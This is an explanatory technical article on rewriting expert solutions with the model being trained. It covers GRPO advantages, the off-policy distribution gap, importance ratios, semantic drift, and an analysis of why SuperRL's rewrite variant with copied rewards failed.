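# Rewriting expert solutions with the model being trained: the distribution gap, semantic drift and misassigned rewards

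## Expert solutions, the model's own distribution and the idea of rewriting

Language models learn to solve mathematics and programming problems partly from expert solutions, which are correct worked solutions written by a person or a stronger model. These often read quite differently from what the model in training would write, and training on them directly can be unstable or weaken skills the model already had. One remedy is to have the model restate each expert solution in its own words, then train it on the restatement. The restatement usually looks more like the model's own writing, but it may also change the solution's meaning. A training procedure that still treats it as expert work can then reinforce bad reasoning.

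### Two ways to train a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given a problem and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks the next action in a given state, so a language model is a policy. *RePO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the problem plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. Multiplying the token probabilities gives π(y | x), the probability that the policy π answers problem x with the complete response y. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the policy produces it 36 percent of the time.

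Supervised fine-tuning takes a problem x with an expert solution y* and adjusts the parameters of the model π to make y* more probable. It minimises the loss −log π(y* | x), a sum with one term per token. A token that the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore acts mostly on the places where the expert's text differs from what the model would have written. The loss does not take into account whether a token matters to the argument. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, expresses this as a fixed coefficient of 1 on every token of the data.

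In reinforcement learning with an answer check, the policy writes its own attempts. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and training then makes attempts with higher rewards more probable. The check ignores everything before the final answer, so a flawed derivation that reaches the right answer gets full reward. A step check tests the reasoning itself, and *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant in which a trained model scores every step. However, this requires more resources and introduces the scoring model's errors.

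*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind most of the work on rewriting. For each problem the policy writes a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of attempt i, meaning how much better it did than a baseline, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token of attempt i gets this same advantage. A positive value pushes the probabilities of those tokens up, a negative value pushes them down. The group mean serves as the value estimate, the reward one would expect the policy to earn on this problem. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network (a critic) to supply that estimate, and the critic is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO does without it.

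Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias in the formula, because dividing by the small standard deviation of a group with nearly uniform results inflates the advantages. For a success rate p, the advantage of a correct attempt is √((1−p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes this in explaining why its method leaves the division out. Placing one expert solution or rewrite among seven failures therefore gives that text the strongest training signal in the group.

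### When every attempt fails

Now let all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and each numerator is 0 − 0. The standard deviation is zero as well, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages come out at exactly 0. The update multiplies each token's gradient by its advantage, and so the group teaches the policy nothing about the problem, however close some of the attempts came. (Eight correct attempts cancel in the same way, which is less of a loss.)

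This is common. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1−p)^G. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write code for AMD's graphics processors, calculates this for a success rate of 6 percent and groups of eight. The result, 0.94⁸, is about 0.61, so about three groups in five carry no signal. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, found more than 35 percent of problems in this state when training models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

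Sampling more attempts can help if the model succeeds often enough. At a 6 percent success rate, all the attempts in a group of 64 fail only 2 percent of the time. At a success rate of one in a thousand, they all fail 94 percent of the time, and at a rate of zero, more sampling can't help. Zhang, Han and colleagues sample more on the failed problems, then change the baseline for those that remain unsolved. They start from a weak prior over the success rate, so eight failures give an estimate of (0+1)/(8+2), or 0.1, instead of the plain mean of 0. The advantages are then all negative instead of zero, so the update can lower the probability of the eight wrong solutions, but it still has no correct solution to learn from.

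Many training sets come with worked solutions, so a correct solution is often available. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the policy the opening part of a reference solution and lets it generate the rest. *SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) switches to supervised fine-tuning on the expert solution whenever every attempt scores zero. Both methods bring text that the policy did not generate into its training.

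### How far a text lies from the policy

Data is on-policy if the current policy sampled it, and off-policy otherwise. Suppose a policy answers a problem with wrong solution A 60 percent of the time, wrong solution B 39 percent of the time, and correct solution C 1 percent of the time. A hundred on-policy samples would contain about one copy of C. If a stronger model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 10, 40 and 50 percent, a hundred of its samples would contain about fifty copies of C, but all hundred would be off-policy data for the first policy.

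Perplexity measures the mismatch for a particular text as a single number. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, and it equals 1 for a text the policy was certain to write. Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 have a perplexity of 1.18. If the last probability is 0.05 instead, that one unlikely token doubles the perplexity to 2.36.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) measured this for Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. The reference solutions in MATH, a set of competition problems, had an average perplexity of 2.45 under the model, against 1.34 for correct solutions the model had written itself. For MBPP, a set of Python exercises, the figures were 4.83 and 1.16. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on each kind of text. Training on the MBPP reference solutions cut its scores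 on other tasks by 35 percent on average, while training on its own correct solutions raised them by 3 percent. Training on the MATH reference solutions cut its score on MATH itself by 18 percent, while training on its own solutions raised that score by about 10 percent.

A model's own solutions differ from reference solutions in more than probability, so that comparison can't show that perplexity causes the damage. Wu and colleagues tested this more directly in a second experiment. They kept the reference solutions but skipped, during training, every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), roughly a fifth to a quarter of the text. The average drop in scores on other tasks shrank to less than half a percent, and scores on the trained tasks rose. This is decent evidence that the improbable tokens cause the harm, at least in small models and with LoRA, a technique that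 trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Expert solutions can come from humans or from stronger models. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that solutions from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 had clearly lower perplexity than human-written ones under two much smaller models. A human's terse solution may therefore be further from the policy's distribution than a stronger model's solution to the same problem. The paper hypothesized that a model learns better from text it is familiar with.

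Reinforcement learning has a standard correction for off-policy data, the importance ratio, which is the probability of a text under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. In the example above, the ratios for the stronger model's samples are 0.6/0.1 = 6 for A, about 0.98 for B, and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for C. Weighting each sample by its ratio turns an average over the stronger model's data into an average over the policy's own. Half of the stronger model's samples are correct, and weighting each of these by 0.02 gives 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, the policy's own success rate. But C, the one solution worth learning from, now counts for only a fiftieth of an unweighted sample, while the wrong solution A counts for six.

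The problem gets much worse with real solutions, because the ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 200 tokens has a ratio of 0.9, the product is about 7 in ten billion. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat supervised fine-tuning as an off-policy problem and attribute the trouble to a large gap between the two distributions, which skews the weights so much that a few samples dominate and the updates become erratic. The denominator is also hard to obtain. Nobody knows how likely a human author was to write a given sentence, and a stronger model may use a different token vocabulary, as Xia and colleagues point out. Zhao and colleagues set the denominator to 1, which leaves the policy's own token probability as the weight.

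Ordinary GRPO also uses the ratio, but the two distributions it compares are close. A frozen copy of the policy generates the attempts, and the live policy then takes one or more update steps on them. At the first step, every ratio is 1. If a token had probability 0.20 under the frozen copy and the live policy now gives it 0.25, its ratio is 1.25. GRPO clips ratios to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, so once a token with a positive advantage passes the upper limit, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but it doesn't reduce the gap between an expert's text and the policy's own distribution.

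### The rewriting step

Rewriting changes the training data, whereas clipping and weighting change the update. An expert solution can be improbable under the policy because of its phrasing, notation or skipped steps, or because it contains an idea the policy lacks. Rewriting aims to remove the improbability that comes from presentation while keeping the idea.

The procedure starts with a prompt that contains the problem x, the expert solution y* and an instruction. The instruction in *Mind the Gap* tells the model to learn from a teacher's solution and then solve the problem "in your own way, not by copying". The warning is needed because a model given a complete solution can satisfy most requests by repeating it, and a verbatim copy would leave the distribution gap unchanged.

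The policy then samples a response to this longer prompt, and that response is the rewrite. It comes from the guided distribution π(y | x, y*), whereas an ordinary attempt comes from the unguided distribution π(y | x). Because the prompt contains the answer and a way to reach it, the policy can often write a correct solution to a problem on which all its unguided attempts failed.

The rewrite may then be checked, usually by its final answer. Zhao and colleagues sampled ten rewrites, kept one at random from those with the correct final answer, and fell back on the original expert solution when none passed. Wu and colleagues, who also tested rewriting, discarded rewrites with wrong final answers but did not examine the intermediate reasoning. Such a filter ensures that the rewrite's final answer is correct but provides little evidence about the reasoning that led to it.

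Finally, the expert solution must be removed from the prompt, because the deployed model will face problems without one. The training example contains only the problem as the prompt and the rewrite as the response, and the update raises the probability of the rewrite under π(y | x). The policy therefore trains without the expert solution on text it wrote with that solution in the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the rewrite also needs a reward, and a designer can either score the rewrite itself or reuse the expert solution's reward.

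A small example shows what a good rewrite looks like. A jacket costs $80; a shop cuts the price by 25 percent and later raises the new price by 10 percent. What does the jacket cost now? The expert solution is a single line:

> 80 × 0.75 × 1.10 = 66, so $66.

A policy used to explaining itself in sentences might restate it like this:

> A quarter of 80 is 20, so the first change brings the price down to $60. Ten percent of 60 is 6. Adding that gives a final price of $66.

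The rewrite is longer and computes numbers that the expert never wrote down, such as 20 and 6, but it is still faithful. Every new number follows from what the expert wrote, and both versions apply the second percentage to the reduced price, the one step a careless reader would get wrong. A rewrite that took ten percent of the original 80 would have changed the claim. Such a change, introduced while restating a solution, is called semantic drift.

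### From hints to full rewrites

The idea grew out of work in which the model was given only the final answer. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to learn step-by-step reasoning without a large collection of human explanations. They prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples, and it wrote an explanation and an answer for each training question. They kept the explanations that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model.

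The loop stalled on problems the model could not solve, because they added nothing to the training set, just as a group with all-zero rewards gives GRPO no learning signal. Their fix was "rationalization", which they credit to earlier work by Nazneen Rajani and colleagues. For each failed question, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, had the model write an explanation leading to it, and removed the hint before training, as if the model had found the explanation unaided. They noted that this draws explanations from a different distribution, one conditioned on the answer, and suggested viewing it as an off-policy estimate of the original objective.

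The gains varied with the task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent, but rationalized explanations covered just 0.5 percent of the training set, so hints were barely tested there. When adding whole numbers, the model learned sums of several lengths at once with hints, but without them it tended to master one length before making progress on the next.

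Zelikman and colleagues also found that some bad reasoning passed the answer check. On addition problems, faulty working nearly always produced a wrong sum, so the filter caught it. CommonsenseQA questions have five choices, however, so a random guess passes one time in five whatever reasoning comes with it. In some explanations with correct answers, the model merely asserted that the answer must have the property in the question and that the chosen option had it, without saying why. The researchers left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning in such settings.

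Later methods replaced the hint with a complete solution. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce forgetting by having a chat model rewrite entire reference responses before supervised fine-tuning. Rewriting entered reinforcement learning the next year, when Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Like Humans*, placed rewrites into GRPO groups whose attempts had all failed. Xia and colleagues (2026) introduced a version that gives each rewrite a new score.

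## The failure reported in the SuperRL experiments

Liu and colleagues tried rewriting while developing SuperRL and gave it up. In a short appendix passage on failed attempts, they blame semantic drift combined with giving each rewrite the expert solution's reward, whatever the rewrite contained. The passage clearly describes how rewriting could fail, but offers little evidence that it failed this way in their runs.

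### The training setup

The researchers trained open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, most often the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Their main reinforcement learning method was GRPO with five attempts per problem. Each run lasted 500 updates, and each problem and its response were limited to 2,048 tokens combined.

The model earned plenty of reward on some datasets and almost none on others. On GSM8K, the average reward in one run rose from 0.06 to 0.50 within ten updates. On HiTab, a set of questions about statistical tables with nested headings, the average reward never rose above 0.0023 and was zero from the fourth update on. LIMO, a set of 817 hand-picked mathematics problems, was also very hard for the smaller models.

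The reward came from an answer check, which converted final answers to a standard form so that 2x + 4 would match 4 + 2x. The researchers used the same kind of check when preparing data. HiTab has no worked solutions, so they had a large model write some and kept only those that ended in the right answer.

### Expert solutions treated as the policy's own

The first attempt, Variant I, involved no rewriting. The researchers placed expert solutions among the policy's own attempts, scored them with the answer check, and trained on them as if the policy had written them. In the notation used so far, their formula is

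L = E[w(x, y) · log π(y | x)] + λ · E[r(x, y*) · log π(y* | x)]

The first term covers the policy's attempts y, where w is the weight GRPO gives each one. The second covers the expert solutions y*, where r is the reward and λ sets how much they count. (Liu and colleagues call this a loss, but training would have to maximise it, since minimising it would make the rewarded solutions less likely.)

SuperRL reports that this made performance worse on every benchmark, slowed learning and raised the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference copy. The paper attributes these results to the distribution gap, which it says made the gradients noisy, so that training alternated between pushing the policy toward texts it could not produce and reinforcing its own poor attempts.

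That may be right, but the formula suggests another possibility. An expert solution is correct, so the answer check gives it a reward of 1, and the second term becomes λ · log π(y* | x), which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with weight λ. An earlier version of SuperRL added a supervised term to reinforcement learning in much the same way, and Liu and colleagues present it as a success. The main difference is that the earlier version learned its weights during training.

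Weighting made a large difference in their other tests. They tried three ways of combining the two losses on LIMO. Final accuracy was about 6 percent with one learned weight per loss, 2 percent with a single learned mixing ratio, and 1 percent with a separate supervised step after each reinforcement learning step. If the formula describes what they ran in Variant I, a badly chosen λ could explain the failure. The accompanying text suggests they may instead have put each expert solution into the GRPO group, where its weight would depend on the other attempts. In a group with five failed attempts, the expert solution would have an advantage of +2.24 and each failed attempt would have −0.45.

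Direct injection doesn't always end in collapse. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe LUFFY, another team's method that injects expert solutions directly. LUFFY computes the group's mean and standard deviation over attempts and expert solutions together, sets the denominator of the importance ratio to 1, and reshapes the token weights to limit the effect of the mismatch. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, reran LUFFY's training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured an average of 46.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B, which saw much less mathematics in its original training, the average over five benchmarks was only 14.4 percent, and the reward barely changed in 500 updates. The outcome therefore seems to depend heavily on the model,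 and Liu and colleagues don't say which model they used for Variant I.

### Rewritten solutions with the expert's reward

Variant II was meant to close the distribution gap. The researchers gave the current policy the problem and the expert solution and asked for a version with the same meaning. The rewrite ŷ, sampled from the guided distribution π(y | x, y*), then took the expert solution's place in the formula:

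L = E[w(x, y) · log π(y | x)] + λ · E[r(x, ŷ) · log π(ŷ | x)], with r(x, ŷ) set equal to r(x, y*)

The final condition is that the rewrite receives a copy of the expert's reward. Since that reward is 1, the second term is again supervised fine-tuning with weight λ, now on unfiltered rewrites. In the earlier example of the $80 jacket, a policy that cuts the price to $60 and then adds 10% of the original $80 gets $68 instead of $66. The answer check would give this rewrite a reward of 0, but the copied reward is 1, so training makes the mistake more likely.

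Liu and colleagues report that the rewrites fitted the policy's distribution better than the expert solutions did, but often differed from them in meaning, especially in problems with many steps. They express the resulting error in the reward as

E[r(x, ŷ)] < r(x, y*)

On the left side of the inequality, r(x, ŷ) stands for the reward the rewrites deserve, although in the formula above it stands for the reward they received. With an answer check, the left side is the share of rewrites that end in the right answer. If 85 in 100 do, the left side is 0.85, compared with 1 for the expert solutions. The inequality would also hold if 999 in 1,000 did, so it doesn't show how serious the problem was.

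It also leaves out part of Liu and colleagues' concern. They write that the misassigned rewards reinforced spurious reasoning, which includes bad steps that happen to lead to the right answer. A rewrite with such steps passes the answer check and earns 1, as the expert solution does, so it adds nothing to the difference between the two sides. Rescoring with the same check would remove the $68 rewrite but not this one, which would be caught only by checking the steps.

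The other effects the SuperRL paper lists are inflated value predictions, a confirmation bias that builds up over time, and unstable convergence. The paper doesn't spell out the confirmation bias, but the setup allows a feedback loop. The policy produces the rewrites during training, so learning from faulty rewrites may lead it to produce worse ones, which also earn full reward.

It is harder to tell what the "value predictions" are, because GRPO has no critic to make them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) has a critic, and Liu and colleagues ran some experiments with it, but they probably didn't mean those runs. They describe them as tests of their combined loss, and their discussion of the two variants is about GRPO throughout. They may have meant the group average. Five failed attempts have a mean reward of 0, and adding a rewrite with a copied reward of 1 raises the mean to 0.17, even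 though the policy still can't solve the problem unaided. That would be a kind of inflated value estimate, but in their formula the rewrite's reward does not enter the group average. They give no measurements that would settle the question.

### Gaps in the account

Liu and colleagues give no accuracy table for Variant II, and they don't name the model or the value of λ. They don't say how often the rewrites drifted or show one that did. They also don't report perplexities for the rewrites, so they give no number even for their statement that rewriting improved the match with the policy.

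They also describe the outcome inconsistently. When introducing the two variants, they write that validation accuracy fell throughout training in both, but in the passage on Variant II they write only that it brought no gains. A steady fall suggests that the rewrites harmed the model, whereas flat accuracy could just mean that the rewrites taught it nothing new.

The most important omission is a run of Variant II with rescored rewards. This would have been easy, since the answer check already scored every attempt and had filtered the HiTab solutions. A rewrite with a wrong answer would have received 0 and dropped out of the second term. If training had then recovered, the copied reward would be the likely cause of the failure. If it had still failed, the cause would have to be something rescoring doesn't change, such as bad reasoning behind right answers, the remaining distribution gap, or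 λ. Without that run, the copied reward is a reasonable guess about why Variant II failed.

Truncated rewrites could also have contributed to the failure, though this is speculation. The 2,048-token limit covers both the prompt and the response, and a rewriting prompt contains the whole expert solution. If the limit applied here, a 1,500-token solution would leave fewer than 550 tokens for the rewrite. A truncated rewrite would lack its conclusion but could still receive full reward. This would happen most often on hard problems with long solutions.

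Another reason for doubt is that training in this setup often collapsed without any rewriting. In the earlier version of the paper, plain GRPO on LIMO left Qwen2.5-1.5B at 0.0 percent accuracy on five of six test sets, including GSM8K, where the same model reached 77.1 percent when trained on GSM8K itself. If Variant II also collapsed on LIMO, that would be very little evidence about the effect of rewriting.

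In another failed experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on its own attempts when these had earned a reward, and on the expert solution otherwise. No text received a copied reward, yet all three runs on LIMO ended at zero accuracy and none ever exceeded 4.3 percent. On PRM12K, another set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose briefly, then collapsed and did not recover. Liu and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and overfitting to spurious patterns, much the same diagnosis they gave for Variant II. Because copied rewards can't explain this failure, the same symptoms in other experiments are weaker evidence that copied rewards caused them.

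Both Zhang, Yan and colleagues and Xia and colleagues have reported gains from reinforcement learning with rewrites, so the failure does not seem to be inherent in the idea.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a fallback

Liu and colleagues settled on a method that keeps expert solutions out of the GRPO group. As Limozin and colleagues describe it, the method uses supervised fine-tuning to train the policy on the original expert solution only when none of the policy's own attempts is correct. Because the method neither rewrites solutions nor copies rewards, it avoids semantic drift and misassigned rewards, but the distribution gap remains.

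An earlier version made the choice once for a whole dataset. It began with 10 updates of plain reinforcement learning, or 50 with small batches. If rewards stayed low and rarely increased, it switched to a combined loss for the rest of the run:

L = exp(−2σ₁) · L_RL + exp(−2σ₂) · L_SFT + σ₁ + σ₂

Training adjusts σ₁ and σ₂ along with the model. Raising σ₂ reduces the weight of the supervised loss but also adds a penalty to the total, which keeps training from shrinking that weight to zero. For a fixed positive loss L, the weight that minimizes the total is 1/(2L), so a larger loss gets a smaller weight.

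Liu and colleagues tested the combined loss on Qwen2.5-1.5B, training on each of six datasets and testing on all six. It scored higher than plain GRPO in 26 of the 36 combinations and lower in the other ten, all of which involved training on the three easier datasets. The largest gap was on PRM12K after training on GSM8K, where GRPO scored 46.7 percent and the combined loss scored 14.0 percent.

Plain GRPO scored zero on HiTab. The combined loss reached 64.2 percent, but supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO came close, at 60.7 percent. A collapsed baseline makes the combined loss's gains look larger. After training on LIMO, the combined loss led plain GRPO by 70 points on GSM8K, but the lead was 15 points when both runs used PPO, which had not collapsed.

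Lv and colleagues independently developed almost the same fallback rule. Their method, Hybrid Post-Training, also chooses between the two kinds of training based on how many attempts succeed. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it uses supervised fine-tuning for Qwen models only when every attempt fails, but for Llama models whenever at most two in eight succeed. Lv and colleagues report a seven-point gain over their strongest baseline on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Limozin and colleagues report that, in the method's own ablations, supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions worked at least as well as off-policy reinforcement learning on them. This is consistent with the decision to remove expert solutions from GRPO, regardless of why Variant II failed.

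It is less clear whether such switching beats doing one kind of training after the other. Limozin and colleagues found a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, that silently discarded most of each batch's gradient in some configurations and had weakened the supervised baselines in several papers. With the bug fixed, supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO averaged 57.0 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with the 52.7 percent reported for Hybrid Post-Training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 43.7 and 21.5 percent.

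Limozin and colleagues list SuperRL among the methods whose supervised baselines may need an audit, though they did not rerun it. Liu and colleagues used a different framework, verl, which does not rely on DeepSpeed, so the main bug probably didn't affect them. A bigger concern is their learning rate, which was 0.000001 for every method, including supervised fine-tuning. Limozin and colleagues found that a rate five times higher was still too low in their own setup. Together with a larger batch and a different schedule, it lowered the supervised baseline's score by 5.5 points. SuperRL's margin over two-stage training may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline, but this doesn't affect its comparison with plain reinforcement learning.

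## Why a rewrite only partly matches the model's own distribution

A rewrite can preserve the expert's meaning perfectly and still be improbable under the policy. A sentence the model is almost certain to write with the expert solution in its prompt may be very unlikely once that solution is removed for training.

*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to earlier rewriting methods. Those methods sample rewrites from the guided distribution, but fine-tuning acts on the unguided one, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that a rewrite is closer to the unguided distribution than the expert solution was. The paper concludes that rewriting only partly closes the gap.

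A problem that Zhang and colleagues print in full shows where the difference comes from. The task is to find the maximum of (x + 2y + 3)/√(x² + y² + 1). The expert solution uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the policy's rewrite begins by applying it to the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (x, y, 1). When the policy saw only the final answer, it started on Lagrange multipliers instead, a method from calculus. The policy worded the rewrite itself but probably took the choice of inequality from the expert. After that choice, much of the algebra would be likely under either prompt, so the gap may be concentrated in a handful of tokens.

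### The importance ratio for a rewrite

Suppose a trainer wants the average of some quantity f(y), such as the reward, over the policy's unguided responses, but has only rewrites. Multiplying and dividing by the guided probability gives

Σ π(y | x) · f(y) = Σ π(y | x, y*) · [π(y | x) / π(y | x, y*)] · f(y)

where both sums run over all possible responses. The right-hand side is an average over rewrites, with each one weighted by the importance ratio

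w(y) = π(y | x) / π(y | x, y*)

This equation is exact as long as every response that contributes to the left-hand side has some chance of appearing as a rewrite. The denominator is easy to compute for a rewrite because the trainer runs the same model over the text twice, once with the expert solution in the prompt and once without it.

If a token has probability 0.9 when guided and 0.3 when unguided, the ratio of unguided to guided probability is 1/3. Ten such tokens multiply to a ratio of (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.000017, even if the two probabilities are the same for every other token in the solution.

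Most rewrites have small ratios, but the average ratio is exactly 1 (as setting f(y) to 1 in the formula shows), so a few rewrites must have very large ones. For example, a solution might have ten points where the policy either takes the expert's step or does something else. If it takes the expert's step 90 percent of the time when guided and 30 percent when unguided, the ratio at each point is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 when it takes that step and 0.7/0.1 = 7 when it doesn't. About 35 percent of rewrites follow the expert all ten times and have a ratio of (1/3)^10, or about 0.000017. One in ten billion departs from the expert every time and has a ratio of 7^10, or about 282 million.

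The average squared weight measures how much precision is lost by weighting. It is 0.9 × (1/3)² + 0.1 × 7² = 5 for one choice and 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, for all ten. By the usual rule of thumb, a trainer would need nearly ten million weighted rewrites to estimate an ordinary average as well as a single unguided attempt does.

### The policy's own correct solutions

There is a distribution that would avoid these extreme weights. Let p be the policy's unguided success rate on a problem, and define

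π⁺(y | x) = π(y | x) / p if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

In principle, it is simple to sample from the policy's own distribution restricted to correct solutions by letting the policy attempt the problem unaided and discarding the failures. Every correct solution then has the same importance ratio, p, the policy's probability of solving the problem.

It is also the right distribution to fine-tune on. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, use a standard identity for the gradient of the success rate, in which only correct attempts contribute. Dividing that identity by p gives

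∇ log p = the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over samples from π⁺

The right-hand side is the direction in which plain supervised fine-tuning on those samples moves the policy, so a small fine-tuning step on the policy's own correct solutions raises its log success rate without any ratio. Zhao and colleagues first give the policy ten unguided attempts at each problem, keep a correct one at random, and turn to rewriting only when all ten fail. At a success rate of one in a million, a single sample from π⁺ would take about a million attempts, which makes a rewrite an attractive substitute.

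The substitute is imperfect, even after a filter removes the wrong rewrites. Say the unguided policy solves a geometry problem with coordinates 1.8 percent of the time, with similar triangles 0.2 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. Coordinates then account for 90 percent of π⁺. If the expert used similar triangles, the guided policy might use them in 90 percent of its rewrites, use coordinates in 5 percent and fail in the rest. After filtering, about 95 percent of the rewrites use similar triangles, the method behind only a tenth of the policy's own successes. An answer check can't correct those proportions, because both methods pass it. (π⁺ is also only as good as the check that defines "correct".)

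### Bias and variance

A trainer who ignores the ratio trains on the rewrites without reweighting them. This pulls the unguided distribution toward the guided one, which is a different goal from raising the expected reward, so training is biased. Weighting by the full ratio removes the bias but introduces the extreme weights.

Removing the bias completely would also defeat the purpose of rewriting. The exact gradient of the success rate is p times the average gradient over π⁺, so it almost vanishes on a problem the policy solves one time in a million. An exact correction would, on average, reproduce the near-zero signal that rewriting was meant to overcome, so a rewrite needs some bias to teach the policy anything on such a problem.

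Ignoring the ratio also doesn't make the updates explode. As Wang and colleagues note, plain fine-tuning computes its gradient directly from the training texts and never divides by the policy's probability. The enormous weights appear only when someone estimates an average over expert text from the policy's samples. Wang and colleagues use the weights as an intuition for why a large mismatch makes training sensitive. Zhao and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing fine-tuning itself as an off-policy method with unstable weights.

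*ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate argument that a model learns less from improbable texts. After one small update on a single text, the expected reward changes by approximately the step size times the inner product of the gradient from that text and the true gradient of the expected reward. The true gradient is a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability, so the trained text's own term is proportional to π(y | x). The paper argues that the other terms contribute negligibly to the inner product, because gradients in billions of dimensions are nearly orthogonal unless the texts are very similar. On this view, training on an improbable solution barely improves the policy, even if the solution is correct.

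If only a text's own term counted, a policy would learn nothing from its own solutions either, because every long solution has a minuscule probability as a whole. Among Zhao and colleagues' self-solved problems, the average log-probability of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own correct solutions was −83, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁶. Most of the learning must therefore come from the terms that Zhou and colleagues set aside, where an update on one text also helps other correct texts that share steps with it. A weaker version of their claim still seems right: a rewrite should help more if it shares its steps with correct solutions that the policy has some chance of writing unaided.

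### How published methods weight rewrites

The simplest choice is to leave the ratio out, as Wang and colleagues do in their final training stage, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They try to shrink the distribution gap earlier, by training the model that rewrites the solutions.

Zhang and colleagues divide by the guided probability in their version of GRPO. For token t of a rewrite ŷ, their ratio is

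r_t = π(ŷ_t | x, ŷ_<t) / π_old(ŷ_t | x, y*, ŷ_<t)

where π_old is the frozen copy of the policy that wrote the rewrite and ŷ_<t is the text before token t. They call rewrites "fundamentally 'on-policy'", but this formula treats them as off-policy data.

The ratio applies to each token separately. If ten tokens each have a ratio of 1/3, each is weighted by 1/3, whereas multiplying the ratios would shrink the weight of the entire rewrite to 0.000017. Weighting tokens separately keeps the variance manageable, but the correction is no longer exact because it ignores that the preceding text also came from the guided distribution.

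The guided denominator also changes the effect of clipping. With the usual ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.2, which Zhang and colleagues keep, a token that starts at probability 0.3 in an ordinary attempt has an upper limit of 0.36. A rewrite token with a guided probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its rise. In a failed rewrite, clipping removes the gradient from any token whose ratio is already below 0.8, so training can't discourage that token, although it can still encourage it in a successful rewrite.

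Nath and colleagues tested some of these choices. Their guidance was weaker than a full solution, because GPT-4o turned each reference solution into a few hints that left out the calculations. Training became unstable when they put the unguided probability in the denominator, which makes every ratio start at 1 and so treats the guided attempts as on-policy. When they used the guided probability instead, training diverged after about 50 steps with clipping but was stable without it.

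Nath and colleagues blame clipping for inflating the small ratios. But when GRPO uses a token's clipped value, that token contributes no gradient, so inflation alone is an odd explanation. A better one might be that clipping removes the gradient that would make failed guided attempts less likely, though Nath and colleagues didn't test this. Clipping doesn't always prevent improvement, since Zhang and colleagues kept it and still reported gains from rewriting.

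Nath and colleagues also give a proof that guided attempts speed up learning. The proof leaves the ratio out of the update, so it doesn't show which denominator is best. The predicted gain is proportional to the unguided success rate, so it is zero when unguided attempts never succeed.

Any weight based on the guided ratio gives the least weight to the tokens that carry what the policy didn't know. Nath and colleagues partly offset this by multiplying each ratio w by 1/(P₉₀ + w), where P₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the ratios in that attempt. If P₉₀ is 1, the factor is 0.99 for a token with a ratio of 0.01 and 0.5 for a token with a ratio of 1. The improbable token then counts about a fiftieth as much as the other, instead of a hundredth. They describe the benefit as modest and the tests as preliminary.

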